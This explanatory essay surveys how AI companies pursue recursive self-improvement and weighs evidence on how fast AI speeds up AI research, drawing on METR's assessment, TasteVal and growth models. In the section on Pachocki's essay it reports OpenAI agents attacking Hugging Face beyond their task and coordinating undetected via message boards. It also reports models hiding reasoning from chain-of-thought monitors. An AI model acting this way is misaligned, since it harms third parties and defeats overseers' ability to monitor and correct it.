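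Three months later, on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist explained in *An Alien Mind* why the company was pursuing it anyway (Pachocki, 2026). He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He has a "strong expectation" that progress at the current speed "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He bases this on internal results that he doesn't describe, so outsiders can't check it. He gives no date, but expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development. He thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences and calls for "extreme caution".

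In "Intellect we don't fully understand", one of the essay's six sections, Pachocki argues that AI improves mainly because developers run it on larger computers. He treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, and says that significant ones tend to come from people with access to a lot of compute. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the researchers. He also says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on the subject, but doesn't because it regards RSI and automated alignment research as more urgent.

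He also argues that an AI system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. This matters for the timing of RSI because a system might be good enough at AI research while still being poor at many other things.

"Teaching machines to love" is about alignment. Pachocki separates a model's willingness to pursue the goal it has been given from its values, by which he means its ability to act reasonably when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. One common way to train for alignment is to reward a model when a judge, usually another AI, finds that it has behaved well. Pachocki says this can work very well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. His example is an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, and coordinated undetected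 through message boards. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) also describes the incident. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

The values of AI systems matter more as the systems do more of the research, because they will face situations unlike any in their training. Pachocki thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than its predecessor, but he warns that alignment may not improve as fast as intelligence.

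In "Monitoring generalization," Pachocki describes how OpenAI checks whether training has worked. Its main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning directly, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says the company can rely on this method less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. He adds that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hopes researchers can repair the method, but expects limited confidence in monitoring to hold back general AI progress more and more.

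"Scalable defense" contains what Pachocki considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. His argument is that other people's AI will be able to break into computer systems or help create dangerous pathogens, and defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to stop it. This makes sense for securing software, where defenders have limited time to find weaknesses before attackers do. It is less convincing as a reason to automate AI research, which would also produce more capable systems to defend against. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from OpenAI's own models. Pachocki says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

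In "Pacing RSI", the section that has attracted the most attention, Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He reasons that automated research is another, more dramatic way of turning compute into intelligence. If compute has driven progress so far, a company that can also use it to do the research will pull ahead of one that still depends on people. He gives nearly the same reason for why OpenAI pursued much larger computers after 2017.

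Pachocki adds that he doesn't mean researchers should collectively accelerate AI research greatly, especially in the short term. He is explaining what OpenAI should do if others carry on, though he would prefer that they didn't all carry on at full speed. His position is consistent, but if Anthropic and Google reason the same way, each company's work on self-improvement gives the others a reason to pursue it too.

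His second reason is that alignment research and AI progress have tended to advance together. Training models from human feedback made early assistants possible, and better reasoning made it possible to monitor chains of thought. He therefore wants to direct automated research towards new safety methods. But people would have to trust the work of automated researchers whose reasoning, he says, is becoming harder to monitor. He also thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI, so AI would be helping to establish whether AI is safe. People might manage this in small steps, checking each result before relying on it, but that takes time.

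Pachocki says the first of OpenAI's three aims is to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment, and find ways for people to stay in the loop. He says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination.

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on the same day. In it, the company says it doesn't yet know how to get safely all the way to "aligned, full RSI", and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. It lists further reasons for automating research, including cheaper AI for people everywhere and better protection for critical infrastructure, but says these don't make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It says the decision to proceed should depend on human control and democratic choices. OpenAI has also asked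 for mandatory national safety rules, including shared measures of progress towards RSI.

The two documents are consistent if OpenAI is committed to the supervised researcher it plans to have by March 2028 and undecided about anything beyond it. But the work that leads to that researcher also leads to full RSI. By the time the public gets to choose whether to go further, OpenAI may have done most of the research full RSI requires, under competitive pressure that it expects to increase.

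### Google DeepMind's "soft self-improvement"

Google DeepMind's leaders have talked about self-improvement mainly as a way to work faster. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, then the head of the lab, said Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them". Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) called this recursive self-improvement, but such learning counts only if it also helps to build a better model. The same is true of AlphaZero's skill at Go.

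In May, Hassabis said at Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and in the interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he still expected AGI around 2030, though 2029 was now possible. He admitted choosing some of his words to be provocative because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was more restrained about self-improvement, describing what was happening as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. He expected self-improving systems to make research clearly faster, but also to bring risks.

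A few weeks later the lab published *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include the lab's co-founder Shane Legg. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*, the report counts a system as superintelligent only if it could outdo what tens of thousands of experts could achieve together in ten years, on almost every kind of task. The researchers think fully autonomous AI research might make progress faster than exponential. But they treat RSI as only one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and better coordination among many agents. Genewein (2026) sets out the same four in *What comes after AGI?*, a November essay for the lab's own institute.

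One obstacle they discuss is an "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mostly from concepts people have already worked out, and may be good at recombining them without being able to invent new ones. A modern model trained only on the science known before Newton would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity, however much of that data it had. To get past the barrier, an AI system might have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in physical experiments, which can't run as fast as software. The example is a thought experiment, and AI research may need less radical inventions than physics did. But the argument, which comes from inside a frontier company, gives a specific reason why self-improvement might slow down.

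In August Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, in charge of Google DeepMind, and by November he was describing more than soft self-improvement. He said on the lab's podcast that AI agents already controlled part of the compute for developing the next versions of Gemini and used it to run experiments. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, he also said the lab was still far from a complete cycle in which a system develops successive generations without people.

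Ten days later, Kavukcuoglu went further in an interview with the Financial Times. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it with speeding up the release of new models, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was evidently using the term loosely, for AI that helps people build better AI, since he didn't think the full cycle was close.

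His claim is plausible but hard to assess. Radar Digital notes that Google hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research. When Google reported on AlphaEvolve in 2025, it at least gave a figure, the 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time. The pace of releases is a poor substitute for such figures. Google released four Gemini 4 models within about two months, but they are partly different products for different customers. Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon is in between (羅, 2026, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*). A company could release several versions like these quickly without developing the underlying technology any faster.

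Kavukcuoglu said that Google wouldn't remove human supervision entirely, because it wanted to keep systems that exceed human abilities under control. According to 羅, he also said that reaching AGI first remained Google's long-term goal. In 2015, Altman had told Musk that someone other than Google should reach it first.

### Start-ups and other developers

Some newer companies have made self-improvement their whole business. Insurance Journal reports that a growing number of start-ups, including Inherent, are trying to build self-improving AI, and that investors are rushing to fund them. The investors are betting that self-improvement is the way to build AI that is truly human-like or better.

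This is partly a bet against Pachocki's view of how AI progresses. If important new methods tend to come from whoever has the most compute, a small company should find it hard to start a self-improvement loop before OpenAI or Google does. Its best chance would be a method efficient enough to make up for having fewer chips. It could also hope to sell such a method, or the whole business, to a company with enough compute to use it. Either way, the money gives more people a reason to work on RSI, including people outside the few companies that publish safety policies and discuss them with governments.

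Hassabis told Axios in May that "all the leading labs" were quite focused on self-improvement. He is well placed to know, but he was describing his competitors. His remark doesn't show whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft or the leading Chinese developers want full RSI or just better coding tools, and those aims have very different consequences for how long people stay involved.

### Where the companies disagree

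| Company | Claim | Date given | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI is speeding up its own development. Full RSI is possible but not inevitable. | None from the company. Clark: 60% or more by the end of 2028. | Large benefits for science and health. A slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. |
| OpenAI | It focuses research on RSI but doesn't yet know how to reach aligned, full RSI safely. | A supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028. | Staying at the frontier, automating alignment research and building defences. |
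| Google DeepMind | RSI has contributed to Gemini's recent gains. The full cycle is still far off. | AGI around 2030, possibly 2029 (Hassabis). | Faster research, with AGI as the long-term goal. |

The dates are not directly comparable, because Clark is forecasting a system that works alone, whereas OpenAI's goal for 2028 is a system that works under supervision. OpenAI could meet its goal on time even if Clark's forecast is wrong.

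Clark and Hassabis may disagree about whether full RSI or AGI will come first. Clark thinks full RSI will probably arrive by the end of 2028, before Hassabis expects AGI, whereas *From AGI to ASI* presents RSI as one of the ways to get beyond AGI. Clark and Hassabis could both be right if, as Pachocki says, AI needs only some human abilities to have dramatic effects, because a system could then automate AI research before it could do most other things people do. But if good research depends on broad judgement and an understanding of the world, full RSI should arrive with AGI or after it, and Clark's date looks early.

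They also differ over what is missing. Anthropic thinks research taste might be one more skill that improves with the rest, and that most AI development work doesn't need much of it. The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would be a flaw in how current models learn, and more of the same training wouldn't fix it. An AI system that repeatedly picked new research directions by itself and turned out to be right would be more useful evidence than better scores on experiments designed by people, which can't settle the question.

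OpenAI and Anthropic also describe similar work in different ways. OpenAI says it is directing research towards RSI. Anthropic says it is delegating more and more of AI development to AI, and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to RSI. Anthropic's phrasing makes RSI sound like something happening to the company, although Anthropic decides what to delegate.

All three companies say that people will keep some role, but none has said exactly which decisions it would never hand over to AI. Supervision could mean that a person approves every experiment, or that someone reads a summary after the next model has finished training. The difference matters because the slowest steps limit how much faster the whole process can get, a principle known as Amdahl's law. While AI is slow or unreliable, human checks add little to the total time. Once AI does its share almost instantly, people cause nearly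 all the remaining delay, so a company gains the most speed by dropping human checks just when its systems are most capable.

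## How much does AI speed up AI research inside the companies?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published data on how much AI helps their staff. Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much code to its codebase as they did in 2024, and its researchers estimate that AI lets them produce four times as much. Outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks at the company think its models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures could all be right even though they differ, partly because of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go.

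### From faster coding to faster progress

Imagine a research project that takes 100 hours, and suppose AI makes 80 of those hours go ten times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the project now takes 28 hours and the whole is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

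The 20 hours AI doesn't help with have gone from a fifth of the project to more than 70 percent of it.

The amount of code researchers produce can grow faster than the number of projects they finish. Code now takes less work to write, so people ask for more of it, such as extra tests or tools they would once have done without. If a researcher finishes 3.6 times as many projects and each contains 2.2 times as much code as before, total code rises about eightfold.

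Progress can rise by less than output, because researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose waiting used to take up half the time between model improvements, and AI doesn't shorten it. If AI makes the other half 3.6 times faster, improvements arrive only about 1.6 times as fast. A company could then truthfully report eight times the code, 3.6 times the output and 1.6 times the progress. The inputs are invented, but Google's AlphaEvolve is a real case of the same effect. It sped up an operation that took only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so total training time fell by just 1 percent.

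### Code, running time and staff estimates

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably conservative, since Anthropic's tracking misses some of what Claude writes. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes only 80 percent of it, then engineers are writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as they merged in total in 2024, which is hard to believe.

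The share of code written by Claude is a poor measure of how much work it saved, because an engineer may still spend hours deciding what to ask for and checking the results. The eightfold rise for the typical engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 has a similar weakness, and Anthropic says it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to use the eightfold rise in code to estimate the gain in research. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If coding used to be half the job, and each project still needed the same amount of code, total code would less than double however fast coding became, because the other half of the job would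 take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people are using much more code for each project, and how much they gain depends on what that extra code is worth.

Some of the work AI does is useful but wouldn't have justified a person's time. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so Claude didn't save the company four years of paid work. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately.

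In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR criticised an earlier survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The March poll had a decent number of respondents, but they had to imagine doing their current jobs without AI, and many of them hadn't worked that way for a long time.

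OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long its agents run, not how much research they complete. OpenAI says that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. The total includes agents that run side by side and the subagents they start. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday, and a new model that did the same jobs in half the time would lower the figure.

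Other measures of usage have grown even faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher's AI tools generated more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase for employees in legal roles was 13-fold. Nobody at OpenAI claims that researchers are doing 50 times as much research. By August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the November figure at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably wouldn't spend this much on agents that didn't help, but we can't tell from the spending how much they help.

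The number of experiments is a slightly better measure of research speed. In August, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments even if the agents contributed nothing.

### How often agents finish the job

Both companies also measure whether agents succeed at the tasks that staff give them. OpenAI published its latest results on 18 November in its second report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

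That is a large improvement in seven months, and the tasks come from real work instead of a benchmark. But in the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the real success rates were lower. The mix of tasks also changes as researchers learn what agents can do. Researchers may hand over harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or get better at picking tasks that agents can finish, which would exaggerate it.

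Agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. EconoTimes reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75 percent presumably includes both outright failures and jobs that agents finished with help. OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, consistent with Amdahl's law.

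OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern" by September. Its definition doesn't say how often the intern has to succeed at its tasks. If occasional success is enough, the claim is believable, since a month later agents were finishing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. But a human intern who finished a third of their assignments alone would need a lot of supervision, and OpenAI still described people as central to AI development in November.

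Anthropic reports a higher rate, but the two figures are not comparable because the companies sort tasks differently and use different judges. On the most open-ended tasks in Claude Code, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges these sessions and counts one as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

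Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Claude is far better than people at this task, but Anthropic warns against taking 52x as a speed-up in real training. The figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers have already spent years making the code for frontier models efficient. People also chose the goal and the metric, which left Claude with the part of research that is easiest to check.

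### Can AI choose the next experiment?

If agents get very good at running experiments, choosing which ones to run becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic tested this ability on 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March. In each, a researcher working on an open-ended problem had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed a model the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64 percent of the time.

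People are easy to beat at moments chosen because they went wrong, as the company acknowledges. Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds, researchers would have to go wrong in more than about 68 percent of their decisions for Claude to have the better idea more often than not, and presumably they don't. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is still informative, since both models faced the same moments. A model like this could be useful for second opinions, as long as the researcher could tell which ones to ignore.

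Claude did better in the project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. Claude agents closed 97 percent, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. But the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones.

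Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI with human researchers more carefully in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as picking training data and protecting a model from hostile prompts, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The human and AI researchers described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so good programmers had no advantage. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and 120 hours overall.

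Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time human experts and AI models needed to reach a given score. If the best human expert on a task needed 40 hours of computing time and a model needed 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, but even its lower end is above 1, the multiplier for the best human. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

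When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at how good the result was after 40 hours, they found that models improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both findings can be true because most experiments bring big gains early and small ones later. If an expert spends the last 20 hours improving the score slightly, a model that reaches the same score in half the time gets a multiplier of 2, even if it never does much better. So the recent acceleration has been in how quickly models reach a good result, which saves compute but doesn't necessarily lead to better final scores.

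Another AI model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. Most of the better submissions combined existing methods. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new method.

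Ordinary research often has no reliable score to aim at, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks. The models' multipliers fell by roughly half, with Opus 5.0 dropping from 1.12, slightly better than the best expert, to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison with the experts is unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. The best experts were also more careful not to mistake luck for improvement. They checked early on how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

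TasteVal covers only part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and Anthropic says choosing problems is where Claude is still weakest. The tasks were also quick to score and tiny by the standards of a frontier company, where testing an idea can use thousands of chips. But within those limits, TasteVal is the best evidence so far that AI can match experts at designing experiments, and it comes from researchers outside the companies that make the models.

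### METR's estimate of the overall pace

None of these measures shows whether better models are arriving sooner. Tracking the models themselves could show this, but METR (2026) pointed out in July that a speed-up becomes visible only after a company has built the improved model, and that someone then has to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than from people or extra compute.

METR attempted this at Anthropic in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. A small team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, compute, staffing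 and AI use, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it. (An article in TIME on 14 October, by Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, concerned a different report, since METR's team was still at work when it appeared.)

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

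The result depends a good deal on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Its overall judgement was "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. News coverage tended to drop the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for instance, opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure is about well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR isn't sure how closely these track real-world usefulness.

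METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than half the multiplier of 4 that Anthropic's researchers estimated for their own output, and Amdahl's law would predict such a gap. METR also found that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff had seen "signs of life".

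Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, and if so, it suggests that the removed evidence contains something worth copying. But that evidence includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of possible bottlenecks, which a sceptic would most like to see. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities partway through the process.

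In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which METR read. That version put the central estimate only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which was willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup well below 2.

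Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI was much help, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The estimated speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to show whether Anthropic has reached 2, so the decision depends on how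 cautious the company wants to be.

The main challenge to METR's conclusion is about what caused the doubling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024. Coding agents were too weak to explain that earlier doubling, and the likely cause was reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the recent acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024, so their doubling in late 2025 might be the same one-off gain a year later.

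This is a serious objection. METR partly accepts it, because it thinks factors other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025. But to attribute 80 percent of today's acceleration to AI, METR has to believe that the effect of those other factors has since faded and that AI's contribution has grown to replace it. That could well have happened, as Anthropic's models became much better at research during 2026. But the public data can't confirm it, and some of the evidence that might confirm it is in the part Anthropic removed.

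The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a different pattern also fits. Anthropic's scores might have jumped once, when it introduced the larger Mythos models, and then climbed about 1.6 times as fast as before. This acceleration would be smaller than METR's central estimate but well within its range, so the disagreement is more about how large the acceleration is than about whether anything has changed.

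If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its progress should settle at roughly the new rate, but if AI is doing more of the research, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, unless something else holds it back. It may take new tests to tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic's models are already close to the top scores on many of the benchmarks in the index, according to METR.

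## Would self-improvement turn a small lead into a large one?

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year ago, and that AI is the main reason, that wouldn't by itself keep rivals from catching up, since they can use AI in their research too. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay on export controls that because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

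Amodei is right only if AI progress accelerates without much extra labour or hardware and the acceleration favours the leader. Economists' models of research are relevant to both conditions. In these models, progress can accelerate enormously while a follower stays the same number of months behind.

### When does progress feed on itself?

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

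dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, AI companies have already removed duplicated text from their training data, so they can't get that gain again.

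Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

g = k × R^λ / A^β

While people do the research, every improvement raises A and so drags g down. Companies have to keep adding researchers just to hold g steady. It stays constant only when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio

r = λ / β

therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and researchers can estimate it from history. If efficiency has doubled every time research effort doubled, r is 1.

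Now suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do. Whenever the software becomes more efficient, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, so effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Writing R = n × A, where n depends on how many chips the company has, gives

g = k × n^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, g rises as A rises, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1, a condition that Good's argument assumes without stating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. A company could automate its research completely and get one jump in speed, after which progress slows down.

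An r slightly above 1 produces fairly gentle acceleration. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, the company needs about 30 months, and a nearly 60,000-fold gain in efficiency, to reach a pace of one doubling a month. If β is 0.3 instead, r is 2, and the company reaches that pace in about 11 months with a 39-fold gain. In both cases A eventually becomes infinite in the equation, which is impossible in reality, so physical limits must bring r down at some point.

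### How high are the returns?

Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback from automating AI research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

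*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, estimates how large the explosion might be. They ran the growth model many times with randomly drawn values for r, for the penalty on parallel work, for the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for the distance to the limits of software. They put those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, so software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. That is 13 to 34 years of progress at a threefold gain a year, a common estimate of the pace before AI was much help.

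Forethought's summary of the paper gives a probability of about 60 percent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both bigger computers and better software. The estimates assume that AI can already replace human researchers, so they don't forecast when it will.

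The distance to the limits is the least reliable input. Davidson told a commenter on the paper's LessWrong page that he had interviewed people about how far efficiency might exceed the human brain's, and called the results "especially speculative". He also agreed that a wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

Another weakness of Forethought's model is that it adds up all research effort into one quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which seems unlikely. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per chip on tasks it can perform, from capability, the share of research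 tasks it can perform at all.

If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then in Tadepalli's model even unlimited copies can raise research output to at most

(1 / (1 − α))^2.56

times what people would produce alone. With an exponent of 1, this would be Amdahl's law. The higher exponent reflects an assumption that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times the human output, and at 90 percent it is nearly 370 times. But a company gets close to the ceiling only with enough AI labour, and automating more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly. Capability and efficiency must therefore each have returns above 1.

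Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. This figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

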